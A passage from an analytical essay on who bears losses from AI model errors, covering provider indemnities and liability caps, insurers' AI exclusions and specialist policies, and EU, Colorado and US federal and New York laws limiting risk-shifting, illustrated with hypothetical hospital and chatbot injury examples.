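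The hospital then tries to recover its losses from the start-up. ArentFox Schiff's *AI Service Agreements in Health Care*, a law firm's guide, explains that vendors typically try to disclaim responsibility for output that responds to a user's prompt. If the start-up got this disclaimer into the contract, the hospital recovers nothing. Hospitals with more leverage sometimes negotiate a higher cap for harm to patients. One clause in the guide leaves clinical decisions to the customer but makes the vendor liable for output that misses agreed accuracy standards.

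The start-up's claim against OpenAI is weaker. OpenAI's indemnity covers only intellectual property. The company warrants that its services match their documentation, but it specifies in its service terms that they are not intended for diagnosing or treating any health condition. Even if the start-up proved a breach, it could recover only $60,000 unless OpenAI had been grossly negligent or acted wilfully. OpenAI could also argue that the start-up's debt to the hospital is an indirect loss, which the contract excludes altogether.

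The table assumes that the start-up gets the full $60,000 whenever it has to pay the hospital:

| Situation | Hospital bears | Start-up bears | OpenAI bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up has disclaimed all output | $2,000,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Start-up's cap is a year's fees | $1,800,000 | $140,000 | $60,000 |
| Start-up's cap for patient harm is $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $940,000 | $60,000 |
| Patient sues OpenAI instead, and OpenAI enforces its indemnity | $0 | $2,000,000 | $0 |

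When the patient sues the hospital, OpenAI bears very little of the loss. With $60,000 at stake, the $20,000 test from the earlier example would save OpenAI only $3,600 (6%), so these contracts give it no reason to run the test.

OpenAI could lose much more in a direct lawsuit, and the customer indemnity protects it only as far as the start-up can pay. If the start-up has $500,000, OpenAI still bears $1,500,000. Under Anthropic's business terms, Anthropic would probably bear the whole loss, unless the start-up or the patient had broken its rules or an arbitrator accepted the broad reading of "inputs".

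Buying directly from OpenAI would not help the hospital much. The terms for OpenAI's healthcare version of ChatGPT instruct clinicians always to verify the information and not to rely mainly on the output when making decisions about a patient. If the advice were wrong, the hospital could usually recover no more than a year's fees.

### Why the limits travel down the chain

The start-up has a good reason to offer the hospital so little, because it has to pay anything it promises above $60,000 from its own money or insurance. Pinsent Masons' *Supplier AI use 'requires new approaches to liability and risk allocation'* describes this problem in financial services. Suppliers who build on the most advanced models have to accept terms that often disclaim the accuracy of the output, and they may pass those limits on to banks and insurers.

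The same law firm warns that an AI failure may be systemic. A flaw in a model can affect every customer that uses it, whereas a careless human adviser harms one client at a time. If the start-up had promised $1 million to each of 50 hospitals and one patient was hurt at each, it could owe $50 million. It could recover only $60,000 from OpenAI, because the cap covers OpenAI's total liability under the contract.

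Providers require customers to pass some limits on to their users. Anthropic's business customers must tell their users not to rely on factual claims without checking them. OpenAI makes customers responsible for everything people do through their applications, so a deployer that wants to protect itself will put OpenAI's restrictions into its own terms.

Customers can sometimes negotiate protection from these limits. Pinsent Masons advises them to ask suppliers what they have agreed with the model provider. If a supplier can't pass on adequate protection, the customer may be able to persuade the supplier to absorb the risk. Otherwise, the customer should add its own safeguards. In the hospital example, a $1,000,000 cap doesn't change what OpenAI owes, but it gives the start-up a strong reason to compare models and test the one it chooses.

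A vendor that won't cover biased or inaccurate output may agree to check for bias or have people review the results, as National Law Review suggests. This may be better for safety than an indemnity. A start-up with $500,000 can't keep a promise to pay $2,000,000, but it can hire a pharmacist to check answers about drug interactions.

### How closely this resembles construction

In construction, the firm that demands an indemnity is usually the buyer, such as a general contractor, and the subcontractor can add the cost of the indemnity to its bid. An AI provider is the seller, so its customer would have to ask for a discount instead. That is difficult for a small deployer that accepts standard terms online at a published price. Prices may therefore reflect an AI customer's indemnity even less reliably than they reflect a subcontractor's.

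Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025) observe in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* that a handful of organisations dominate the most advanced models, and that applications built around one model's quirks can be expensive to move to another. Switching would probably do little to improve a customer's terms, because the major providers' disclaimers and caps are much alike. Large customers have more bargaining power. Mark Khater, an adviser on AI at the University of Cambridge, told Barry that buyers should negotiate for an accuracy warranty suited to the use, partial cover for losses from serious inaccuracies, and disclosure of known problems. Barry adds that large financial institutions have the power to demand all three, but most don't use it.

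AI customers are usually less able than subcontractors to inspect the hazard. A subcontractor's foreman can walk round the site, see loose plywood on the floor and ask what is under it. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to reverse engineer their services. OpenAI will share independent audit reports once a year, but these concern security, so they won't show how often the model gives wrong medical advice. A deployer can test the model's answers, but the results may no longer apply once the model changes.

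OpenAI can change its service at any time. It promises to notify customers only if an update materially reduces what the service can do, and they then have five business days to decide whether to leave. A change that made a chatbot slightly worse at spotting drug interactions might not require notice. The accuracy clause in ArentFox Schiff's guide also requires the vendor to get the customer's approval before changing the underlying model. A start-up could safely promise this only if its provider kept the old version available.

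(A deployer that downloads an open model can examine it, retrain it and refuse updates. If it does so, it controls the hazard in much the same way as a general contractor controls a site, and the case for making it bear the loss is stronger.)

The comparison favours model providers on monitoring, because they see much less of what their customers do than a general contractor sees of the work on its site. The contractor has its own people there and may have created the danger itself, as Nabholz did. OpenAI's business contract lets it use customers' data to run the service, enforce its rules, prevent abuse and comply with the law. That allows some monitoring, but OpenAI would still know little about how a particular hospital treats its patients. In this respect a provider is more like Hertz, which did not know how its customer would use the loader.

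But the Hertz case also involved a missed defect, and the worker's employer could at least inspect the loader, while a deployer cannot look inside a private model. The Hertz comparison is therefore strongest for accidents caused by how a customer uses the model, and the Nabholz comparison is stronger for flaws that the provider knew about or should have found.

### The case for the providers

Providers can reasonably argue that deployers make many of the decisions that determine whether anyone gets hurt. The same model might write advertisements for a shoe shop or answer questions about medicines for a hospital. The hospital decides to use the model for medicine, and the hospital and the start-up together choose the model's instructions and whether a pharmacist checks its answers. If the provider had to pay for every injury, the hospital would have less reason to hire the pharmacist.

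A provider that charges everyone the same price would also have to spread the cost of those injuries across all its customers. The shoe shop would pay more so that the hospital could pay less, and risky uses would look cheaper than they are. Leaving the loss with deployers avoids this, because each has to weigh the risks of its own use.

Unlimited liability is also hard to price. Terms.Law's *Hundred Dollar Liability Cap* argues that a $20 monthly subscription cannot support it. Suppose each subscriber pays $240 a year, and one in 100,000 suffers a $1,000,000 loss each year. Covering those losses would cost $10 per subscriber, which the provider could easily afford. If the true rate were one in 1,000, coverage would cost $1,000 per subscriber, more than four times the subscription. A provider that doesn't know which rate is right, and fears that a single flaw could cause thousands of losses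 at once, has good reason to refuse unlimited liability.

The providers' defenders add that a model's outputs are probabilistic, so nobody can guarantee that each one is right. Barry finds this somewhat persuasive for a consumer chatbot, but much less so when a company sells the same model at a premium for important decisions. A provider could still promise a maximum error rate on an agreed test and pay if the model exceeded it, as in the clause that makes a vendor liable for missing accuracy standards.

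Uncertainty about the size of losses is a good reason to cap liability, but it doesn't explain why the cap should equal a year's fees. A fixed limit of $500,000 per customer would also prevent unlimited exposure, and would be more than enough to make the $20,000 test worthwhile in the earlier example. A provider with thousands of customers might still find the combined risk too large, because one flaw could trigger many of those payments. It could limit its total payments for any one flaw, or charge more for medical use, as some health-care contracts already do when they set higher caps for riskier applications.

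The difficulty of pricing also doesn't justify keeping quiet about known flaws. Khater expects the real disputes to be about what a provider knew of its system's limitations and when. A requirement to tell the start-up that the model often gets drug interactions wrong would cost the provider far less than covering every injury, and the hospital could then decide whether to let patients ask about their medicines at all.

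## What insurers' behaviour shows

A small deployer that has promised to cover a model provider's losses can usually pay a large claim only if it is insured. Vendors' promises to their customers have the same weakness. Honigman warns that "errors and omissions" policies, which cover technology firms when their products fail, often exclude hallucinations, infringement and leaked data. A vendor may therefore have promised to pay for claims that its own insurer won't cover.

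Insurers can also demand precautions that neither party to a contract asked for. Fire insurers founded the US National Fire Protection Association in 1896, and states and cities still adopt its model safety codes, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CSIS. An insurer that refused to cover untested AI products could similarly undo some of the harm an indemnity causes. So far, though, insurers have been quicker to exclude AI than to set standards for it. CSIS counts more than 60 insurance groups that have filed AI exclusions, and state regulators have reportedly approved over 80% of such requests.

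### How insurers exclude AI

Until recently, ordinary business policies didn't mention AI, so insurers paid for some AI losses because nothing excluded them. Lawyers call this "silent AI" cover. Lyons (2026) explains in *Arising Out of AI?* why insurers want to end it. A badly calibrated AI camera on a production line can pass an entire defective run before anyone notices, leading to thousands of claims instead of one.

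The Insurance Services Office (ISO) drafts the standard forms that most US liability insurers build on. In July 2025 it published optional exclusions for generative AI, for use from January 2026. The broadest, CG 40 47, removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation. Insurance Journal (2026) describes two narrower forms, one that excludes only personal and advertising injury and one that excludes only injuries and damage from products and completed work.

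The insurer W. R. Berkley went further, with an exclusion for any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. CSIS points out that a plaintiff could remove the defendant's cover just by mentioning AI in the complaint. (A sensible plaintiff would try not to, since the insurer may be the only party with enough money to pay.)

Policies without these exclusions may still pay. The law firm Jones Day (2026) thinks cyber and general liability policies may cover some privacy claims involving AI. But when a policy doesn't mention a risk, cover is uncertain until a court rules on it. According to CSIS, a Delaware judge held in February 2026 that more than 20 of Meta's insurers had no duty to defend it against thousands of claims over social media addiction.

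### Counting exclusions and cover

By 31 July 2026, 2,369 generative-AI exclusion records were in force in the United States, up from none in mid-2025. The count comes from Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace, which found 4,078 records altogether (Rosanes, 2026, *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*). Each record is a filing with a state regulator, not a policy, so an insurer that files one form in 30 states could create 30 records before any customer loses cover.

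Some insurers may never use the exclusions they have filed. AIG has said it has no current plans to use its own. Joe Lam, who helped write the ISO forms, told Insurance Journal in July that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them. The count also leaves out "surplus lines" insurers, which cover unusual risks and don't file their forms in the same way. It would also miss the quieter changes that Fenwick, another law firm, describes, such as new definitions and application questions. The figure is therefore good evidence that insurers quickly obtained the right to exclude AI, but poor evidence of how many deployers have lost cover.

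Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, looked at new cover as well as exclusions. In May 2026 they compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products, ordinary types of policy and exclusions. Of the 1,430 combinations, they found a public position on 461:

| Position | Combinations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Expressly covered | 243 | 52.7% |
| Unclear | 127 | 27.5% |
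| Excluded | 91 | 19.7% |

Several products expressly cover hallucinations, copyright infringement and leaks of sensitive information. None expressly covers "shadow AI", where employees use AI tools without permission, and none covers the combined losses if one widely used model fails and many policyholders claim at once.

The 52.7% figure makes cover look easier to get than it is. Fourteen of the 26 items were products designed to cover AI, and a start-up's new policy counts as much as a standard policy that thousands of firms hold. Leung and colleagues relied on marketing materials rather than signed contracts, and call their figure an upper bound. They counted the ISO forms as excluding only three threats, although the forms would exclude many more if read literally.

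A table from the Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank, gives nearly the opposite impression. It covers ordinary business insurance and marks about 80% of its 112 combinations of risk and policy as excluded. Both impressions can be roughly right, because specialists now sell cover that ordinary policies lack. But a small deployer probably has only ordinary policies. In *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026), Erin Kenneally, whose company aims to supply insurers with evidence for pricing AI risk, says that most companies haven't bought AI-specific insurance.

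The new products don't closely match the harms that occur, either. A companion to Leung and colleagues' study examined 3,054 public AI incidents. Seven products covered model drift (a gradual decline in accuracy as conditions change), although the study found no incidents of it. Only three covered deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent problem.

### Policies that require testing

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a San Francisco start-up, offers up to $50 million of cover for AI agents. Customers must first obtain a certificate under its AIUC-1 standard, which outside evaluators check every quarter. Beazley, a much older insurer, asks applicants structured questions about how they govern their AI.

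Munich Re's aiSure, on sale since 2018, works more like a provider indemnity. An AI company guarantees its customers a certain level of performance, such as a maximum error rate, and Munich Re backs the guarantee. In one case Munich Re insured a mortgage-screening tool that it had evaluated itself. The hospital in the earlier example needed something close to this, a seller's promise backed by a company that had examined the model and had the money to pay.

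These policies offer little cover by the standards of AI litigation. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* reports that stand-alone AI policies have limits of $2 million to $50 million and cost from a few hundred dollars to several hundred thousand dollars a year. These ranges are weak evidence of how likely insurers think a loss is, because they don't show which premium buys which limit. A $200,000 premium would cover the expected cost of a 2% annual chance of a $10 million loss, but only a 0.4% chance of a $50 million loss.

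Some AI cover also leaves out the firms that most need it. AXA XL's generative AI endorsement (an amendment to its cyber policy) covers companies that develop or deploy their own models, but not companies that use a service such as ChatGPT. CSIS suggests that insurers find it easier to check a company that controls its model than one that can't inspect the model it uses.

The largest providers can't buy enough insurance either. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million of cover for AI risks, a fifth of what Anthropic agreed to pay in its copyright settlement. The shortage of insurance may leave some victims unpaid after a catastrophe, but it also means a rich provider bears most of a large loss itself, unless it can pass the loss to its customers.

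### A deployer whose policy excludes AI

Suppose a small firm uses a provider's model to build a chatbot for hardware shops. The chatbot tells a shopper to mix two cleaning products, and the fumes cause a $1,000,000 injury. The firm has $300,000. Its contract with the provider requires it to indemnify the provider for any claim over the chatbot and to carry $1,000,000 of liability insurance.

The odds and costs are those of the earlier example: a 10% chance of an accident, which the provider's $20,000 test cuts by six percentage points and the deployer's $15,000 review by two. The result depends on the deployer's policy and on whether the shopper can sue the provider:

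| Deployer's policy | Can the shopper sue the provider? | Who bears the $1,000,000 | Who takes care | Expected total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covers AI without conditions | Yes | Insurer | Nobody | $100,000 |
| Covers AI, but the insurer first insists on the review | Yes | Insurer | Deployer | $95,000 |
| Excludes AI | Yes | Deployer $300,000, provider $700,000 | Provider | $60,000 |
| Excludes AI | No | Deployer $300,000, shopper $700,000 | Nobody | $100,000 |

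If the policy covers the claim without conditions, neither firm saves anything by being careful. If the policy contains the CG 40 47 exclusion, the claim would bankrupt the deployer, making its indemnity mostly worthless and leaving the provider to pay the remaining $700,000. The provider therefore runs the test and the chatbot is safer, as with the $300,000 deployer in the earlier example.

That works only if the provider knows the indemnity is mostly worthless. A provider that believes its customer is insured will expect the indemnity to pay and won't test, so nobody takes care. Honigman warns that a certificate of insurance isn't enough, and that a firm relying on one should confirm that the policy covers AI claims. Naming the provider as an additional insured wouldn't help, since the same exclusion would apply. The deployer may not know about the exclusion either. Gallagher's *What construction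 companies should know* notes that most construction contracts don't address AI exclusions, so a contractor may accept an uninsured risk, or break a promise to carry insurance, without realising it.

In the last row, neither the shopper nor the deployer can recover anything from the provider. The exclusion therefore leaves the accident as likely as it was under unconditional insurance, but the shopper now goes without $700,000 in compensation.

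Legal fees make this worse. Haynes Boone's *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies* quotes a clause that excludes defence costs as well as damages. If the deployer spends $100,000 on lawyers, including the provider's lawyers if it promised to defend the provider, it has only $200,000 left to pay for the injury.

The best outcome in this example requires the insurer to set conditions as well as pay claims. If the insurer insisted on the review and refused to cover chatbots built on untested models, the provider might have to test to keep its customers. If it did, the total would fall to $55,000.

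### Insurers as private regulators

*Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) argues that insurers often have good reasons to reduce risk. Lower risks mean fewer claims and cheaper premiums, which attract customers. Car insurers, for example, funded crash ratings and lobbied for airbags. Trout now works at AIUC, which would benefit if policymakers accepted this argument, but finished the research before joining.

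Trout's most useful argument for customer indemnities is an analogy with fire insurance. A homeowner who builds in brick also protects the neighbours but has no financial reason to count that benefit, whereas an insurer that covers the whole street does. In the earlier example of ten deployers, testing the provider's model cost $20,000 and was worth $6,000 to each of them. An insurer that covered all ten would value the test at $60,000, but one that covered only three would value it at $18,000 and wouldn't pay for it. Insurers could therefore solve the deployers' collective-action problem, but only if one of them covers enough of a provider's customers or several act together.

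Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, expect much less from insurers because of what happened with cyber insurance. Companies seldom had to report attacks other than breaches of personal data, so insurers had little idea how often those other attacks happened. A surge of ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers, and they doubled or tripled many customers' premiums.

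Insurers also struggled to tell careful customers from careless ones. They relied on questionnaires that missed important details of how companies had set up their defences, and they mostly based premiums on revenue and industry. In the chatbot example, an insurer that could see the deployer's review would cut the premium by $20,000, more than enough to pay for the review. If the insurer priced by revenue instead, it would offer no discount, and the deployer would save $15,000 by skipping the review.

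In Shavell's analysis, firms buy only partial cover when insurers can't observe how much care the firms take. *AI Liability Insurance With an Example in AI-Powered E-diagnosis System* (Ge and Zhu, 2023) models such a policy for an AI company. But partial cover wouldn't get the chatbot firm to pay for the review, because the firm has only $300,000 to lose.

Schwarcz and Wolff add that cyber insurers often didn't know which defences worked. The lawyers whom insurers supplied after an attack sometimes didn't want anyone to record which safeguards had been in place, in case the victims sued. This reduced the policyholder's liability without preventing the next attack. Schwarcz and Wolff expect similar trouble with AI agents and chatbots, though they accept that insurers could probably price the risk of driverless car crashes, which are public and leave plenty of data.

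Trout replies that cyber insurers have recently improved. They now scan customers' systems continuously and have agreed to require certain controls, such as multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login). Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* also credits nervous insurers with making multi-factor authentication standard. This shows that insurers can change what companies do, but it is weaker evidence that they made companies safer. A measured fall in successful attacks would be better evidence of that.

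Trout also thinks the lack of past data matters less for AI, because an insurer can cheaply test a live system by attacking it before agreeing to cover it. Such testing works well for prompt injection, but it is less helpful for judging whether a hospital's staff will rely too much on a chatbot's advice, which depends on the staff as much as on the model.

Trout argues that even crude premiums may help, because they rise with the scale of a company's activity and so discourage reckless expansion. But customer indemnities weaken this argument. If deployers have agreed to pay for the provider's accidents, their premiums rise, and the provider's may even fall. The provider then bears the cost only if it loses customers or has to lower its prices. The Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a set of comments on a Californian policy report,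 argues that insurance is unlikely to make companies bear the costs they cause unless they are also liable for them. An insurer likewise has little reason to demand tests from a provider whose customers will pay its claims.

Both sides want companies to disclose more about AI risks and incidents. CSIS accepts that cyber insurers priced risk without doing much to reduce it, and wants a national database of AI incidents so that AI insurers can do better. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a July 2026 report led by AIUC, is more hopeful about the size of the market and predicts that insurers could offer coverage limits in the billions by 2030, but only if the industry coordinates.

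Requirements can also give an insurer a way to avoid paying. Underwriters now ask AI companies for records of bias tests and human oversight. David Halbreich, a lawyer who represents policyholders, says in *When AI quietly breaks things, who pays?* (Zorz, 2026) that an insurer may treat such disclosures as warranties and use them to deny a claim. A deployer that makes a small mistake could then lose cover, as it could under Microsoft's copyright conditions.

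### What insurance data could reveal about indemnities

Insurers retreating from AI worry about missing data and about one model failing for thousands of customers at once. They would have both worries even if no AI contract contained an indemnity, so their retreat is not evidence that indemnities have made anyone careless.

Claims data can't settle the matter yet. Leung and colleagues found no published loss records for any of the AI-specific products. AIUC and Armilla, another specialist, had been selling them for less than two years. Risk & Insurance's *Human Error, Not AI Agents, Is Driving Cyber Losses* (2026) reports that the cyber insurer Resilience had seen no attacks by autonomous AI agents in its claims up to June 2026, although researchers had documented some elsewhere. Exclusions will also distort future data. If insurers stop covering AI accidents, paid claims could fall while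 accidents become more common.

Premiums would be hard to interpret too. An insurer should charge more to a deployer that has indemnified its customers, because the deployer may have to pay for more claims. That would be true even if the indemnity had no effect on how carefully the provider tested its model.

A better study would take a provider that changed its standard indemnity and use difference-in-differences to compare accidents involving its models with accidents involving a rival's. An insurer that covers many AI deployers could collect much of the data by recording each customer's provider and indemnity terms at every renewal. It would also have to record accidents that its policies exclude, which it currently has little reason to do.

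## Laws that limit risk-shifting in AI contracts

Several legislatures have already acted without waiting for insurers to collect this data. Some of their laws prevent contracts from taking away a victim's claim. Others void risk-shifting clauses between firms, as the state construction statutes do. Others impose duties on firms, such as testing or disclosure, regardless of who has agreed to pay for accidents. Protecting the victim's claim may not make anyone more careful, because a provider that has to pay the victim may still be able to recover the money from its customer.

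### The EU's product liability directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 on liability for defective products* (2024) makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products even if they were careful. It counts software as a product, and one of its explanatory paragraphs treats companies that develop AI systems as manufacturers, as DataGuidance's *EU* (2024) notes. The directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under a 1985 law unless somebody substantially modifies them.

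Suppose the hospital patient who got wrong advice about two medicines lived in the EU. The patient could sue the start-up as the chatbot's manufacturer, and also the model provider if the model was a defective component. When several firms are liable, each can owe the full amount, according to the chart *EU Product Liability Directive 101*. No contract can exclude or limit what they owe the injured person, so a term capping the patient's claim at $100 would have no effect.

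The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of private data. It doesn't cover discrimination, breaches of privacy or purely financial losses, and only individuals can claim. The customers whose records leaked from the bank's chatbot would have to rely on other laws, such as data protection law.

The directive does much less to restrict contracts between firms. A firm that has compensated the patient can claim money back from the other liable firms (recourse), but national law sets the terms. The ban on limiting liability protects only the injured person, so a model provider that pays the patient can still try to enforce a customer indemnity against the start-up.

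The directive expressly allows a manufacturer that builds a small firm's software into its product to waive its right to seek recourse from that firm if the software is defective. When it put the software on the market, the firm must have been a small enterprise, which EU law defines as having fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in annual turnover or assets. Linked companies count towards these limits, so a large AI company cannot qualify by setting up a small subsidiary.

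When a manufacturer waives its right to recover damages from a small software firm, the firm has less reason to check its software. But victims can still sue the firm, and it could seldom have paid a large claim anyway. The manufacturer has more reason to test the software before using it, because it knows it can't recover the money from the firm.

### Written agreements under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates conduct directly. Reed and colleagues find its vocabulary unhelpful because the Act calls the developer of an AI system the "provider" and the organisation that uses it the "deployer". In the hospital example, the start-up would be the provider of the chatbot, the hospital the deployer, and the model company the start-up's supplier.

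The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, which include many medical and hiring tools, to manage risks, test the systems and keep technical records. Article 25 determines who has these duties when several firms are involved. A company takes them on if it substantially modifies a high-risk system or adapts an ordinary system to a high-risk purpose, regardless of its contracts. It also takes them on if it puts its own name on another firm's high-risk system, but in that case the two firms can agree to divide the duties differently.

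Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with its suppliers. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. Reed and colleagues report that firms in the supply chain keep their knowledge of risks to themselves, probably to protect commercial confidentiality, and this rule could help with that problem. The start-up could use it to ask how often the model gets drug interactions wrong. Suppliers of free, open-source components don't need such an agreement, but suppliers of general-purpose models do, even if the models are open-source.

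When a company repurposes someone else's system, the original provider normally has to cooperate with that company. It can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A term like OpenAI's exclusion of diagnosis and treatment might have that effect.

The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems were originally due to apply from August 2026 in most cases. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring. Once the rules apply, Article 25 will require firms to share information and do safety work, but it won't void an indemnity or a liability cap, so firms can still decide who pays if that work fails.

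### Suing the vendor for discrimination

In the United States, a victim can sometimes sue an AI vendor directly under laws much older than the technology. In 2023 Derek Mobley sued Workday, whose software helps employers screen job applicants, rather than the employers. Mobley, who is Black and over 40 and has anxiety and depression, said he had applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's system without success. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied.

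In July 2024, a federal judge in California allowed a claim in *Mobley v. Workday* that Workday had acted as the employers' agent (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, *Law at the Speed of AI*, 2026). Federal discrimination law applies to an employer's agents as well as to the employer. Mobley's complaint alleged that Workday did part of the employers' traditional job of choosing which candidates to reject, which a company selling an ordinary spreadsheet does not do. The ruling only let the claim proceed, although *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026) treats the case as a finding of liability. In May 2025, the judge also let Mobley invite other applicants over 40 to join his age-discrimination claim.

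Direct suits matter for safety because they give the vendor a financial reason to fix flaws that affect all its customers. A customer indemnity could remove that reason by making the employers reimburse the vendor for its losses.

Some US courts refuse to enforce indemnities for discrimination. In *Equal Rights Center v. Niles Bolton Associates* (2010), an apartment company that had settled claims that its buildings were inaccessible to disabled people sought reimbursement from its architect. A federal appeals court refused because Congress had placed the duty to comply on the owner, and an owner who could pass on the whole cost would have less reason to comply. In a related 1981 case, the Supreme Court held that federal employment discrimination law gives an employer no right to make a union share the cost of a judgment.

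The apartment case shows how this moral hazard argument against construction indemnities can go wrong. The architect drew the plans and may well have been the least-cost avoider, yet it didn't have to reimburse the owner. Another federal appeals court took a narrower approach in *City of Los Angeles v. AECOM Services* (2017), letting the city pursue a contractor over an inaccessible bus facility to the extent that the contractor's own mistakes had caused the city's liability. That is close to a limited-form indemnity and gives both parties a reason to be careful.

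### Colorado's ban on some AI indemnities

Of these rules, Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* is the most similar to the anti-indemnity statutes that govern construction contracts. It covers technology that materially influences decisions about education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential government services. If such a decision breaks Colorado's discrimination laws, a court must divide the fault between the developer and the deployer. The bill voids clauses that require one of them to indemnify or defend the other for the other's own discriminatory acts or omissions.

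Suppose a hiring tool ranks older applicants lower, and a court awards them $500,000. The court puts 70% of the fault on the developer, which trained the tool on biased data, and 30% on the employer, which ignored a warning. Under the ban, a customer indemnity can't make the employer pay the developer's $350,000, and a provider indemnity can't make the developer pay the employer's $150,000.

The law makes an exception for uses that the developer neither intended nor marketed. If an employer uses a scheduling tool to rank applicants, for example, the developer can keep its indemnity as long as it gave its customers the required documentation. This seems right, because the developer could hardly have tested for a use it didn't expect. The law also doesn't restrict insurance, so a developer could probably still ask to be an additional insured on the employer's policy, the workaround that New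 York allows in construction.

General-purpose chatbots may fall outside the law, because they don't count as decision-making technology if nobody configures or markets them for these decisions and an acceptable use policy forbids that use. A provider can therefore use its own terms to affect which law applies, as it can under Article 25 of the AI Act. The ban also covers only discrimination, so it would not help the start-up in the hospital example, where wrong advice about medicines causes an ordinary injury.

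The same law imposes duties that don't depend on who pays. Developers must tell deployers about a tool's known limitations and harmful uses, the kinds of data used to train it, and updates likely to affect its performance. This is more than many AI contracts promise, and it would help deployers judge the risk they are taking on. But only the state's attorney general can enforce these duties, so a deployer that didn't receive a warning can't sue under this law. Until 2030, a firm will also usually get 60 days to fix a violation before enforcement.

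Governor Polis signed the bill on 14 May 2026, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins (2026). It replaced a 2024 law that never took effect. Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) lists a federal lawsuit and an executive order criticising state laws on algorithmic discrimination among the pressures behind the change. On 20 November, Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, still expected the new law to start on 1 January 2027. The law applies to decisions made from that date, so it will probably affect contracts firms have already signed.

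### The AI LEAD Act and New York's RAISE Act

The U.S. Congress' *AI LEAD Act* (2025), which Senators Durbin and Hawley introduced in September, would let people sue AI developers for careless design, inadequate warnings, broken warranties and unreasonably dangerous defects. A developer could not use its contract with a deployer to waive rights, rule out a court or procedure, or "unreasonably" limit liability for harm from these failings. The same ban would apply to the terms that developers and deployers give users. Anyone could sue over a forbidden term, so a company that used one would risk a lawsuit as well as having a court ignore the term.

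The ban would probably cover the mandatory arbitration clauses in many AI contracts. *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI* (Newman and Sawicki, 2026) identifies new variations on these clauses and warns that AI terms can eliminate entire causes of action. The ban might also cover the $60,000 cap between the start-up and OpenAI, which would leave the start-up with most of a $2,000,000 loss. But the bill doesn't define "unreasonably", so a court would have to decide how low a cap can be.

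The bill is even less clear about customer indemnities. A provider could argue that an indemnity doesn't limit its liability, because the patient can still collect the full amount from the provider. The start-up could answer that a provider who is fully reimbursed has no liability in practice. The summary in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section AI LEAD Act* repeats the ban's wording and doesn't resolve the question.

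The bill mostly moves deployers' losses back to the developer. If a hospital used a model as its developer intended, a court would dismiss the hospital from the case as long as the developer was also a defendant and could pay. If the developer was insolvent or beyond the reach of US courts, the hospital could have to pay in its place. The hospital could then claim the developer's share back, but it would often recover little.

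The bill treats a deployer as a developer only if the deployer substantially modifies the product or intentionally misuses it. A hospital that failed to check the product's answers would not count as a developer. Unless state law made the hospital pay, it would have little financial reason to hire a pharmacist to check them. In the earlier accident model, the total cost would then be $60,000, compared with $55,000 in the best outcome.

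PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act* page lists the bill as introduced, the first step in Congress. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

The effect of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is less certain because legislators rewrote it. Best Law Firms' *New York's RAISE Act's Implications for AI Companies* reports that the Act voids contracts that shift liability for compliance to somebody else. But according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), Governor Hochul signed a substantially overhauled version in March 2026 that closely follows California's law on frontier models (the most advanced AI models). Earlier summaries are therefore unreliable for the law that will apply from January 2027. The rule that Best Law Firms describes also concerned penalties that the state's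 attorney general could seek, not damages owed to injured people, who had no right to sue under the Act.

These laws have quite different effects on the contract terms that matter most for incentives:

| Law | Term limiting the victim's claim | Customer indemnity | Cap between the firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU product liability directive | Void | Left to national law | Left to national law, with an express waiver for small software makers |
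| Colorado's law | Not covered by the ban | Void for the provider's own discrimination | Not mentioned |
| AI LEAD Act (not passed) | Void if it waives rights or unreasonably limits liability | Unclear | Void if unreasonable |

### A construction-style rule for AI

None of these laws contains a general rule against making one firm pay for another's negligence. If a state adopted such a rule for AI, modelled on the stricter construction statutes, any clause would be void to the extent that it made one firm pay for another's negligence.

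Take the patient's $2,000,000 injury again. A jury puts 60% of the fault on the model provider, which ignored test results that revealed the problem, and 40% on the start-up, which had nobody check the chatbot's answers. Suppose a newspaper also brings a $2,000,000 copyright claim, and the fault for that divides the same way. The start-up can pay in full except where the table gives it less money:

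| Clause | Who the victim sues | Provider bears without the rule | Provider bears with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer indemnity | Provider | $0 | $1,200,000 |
| Customer indemnity, but the start-up has only $500,000 | Provider | $1,500,000 | $1,500,000 |
| $60,000 cap on the provider's liability | Start-up | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| Provider's copyright indemnity | Start-up | $2,000,000 | $1,200,000 or $2,000,000 |

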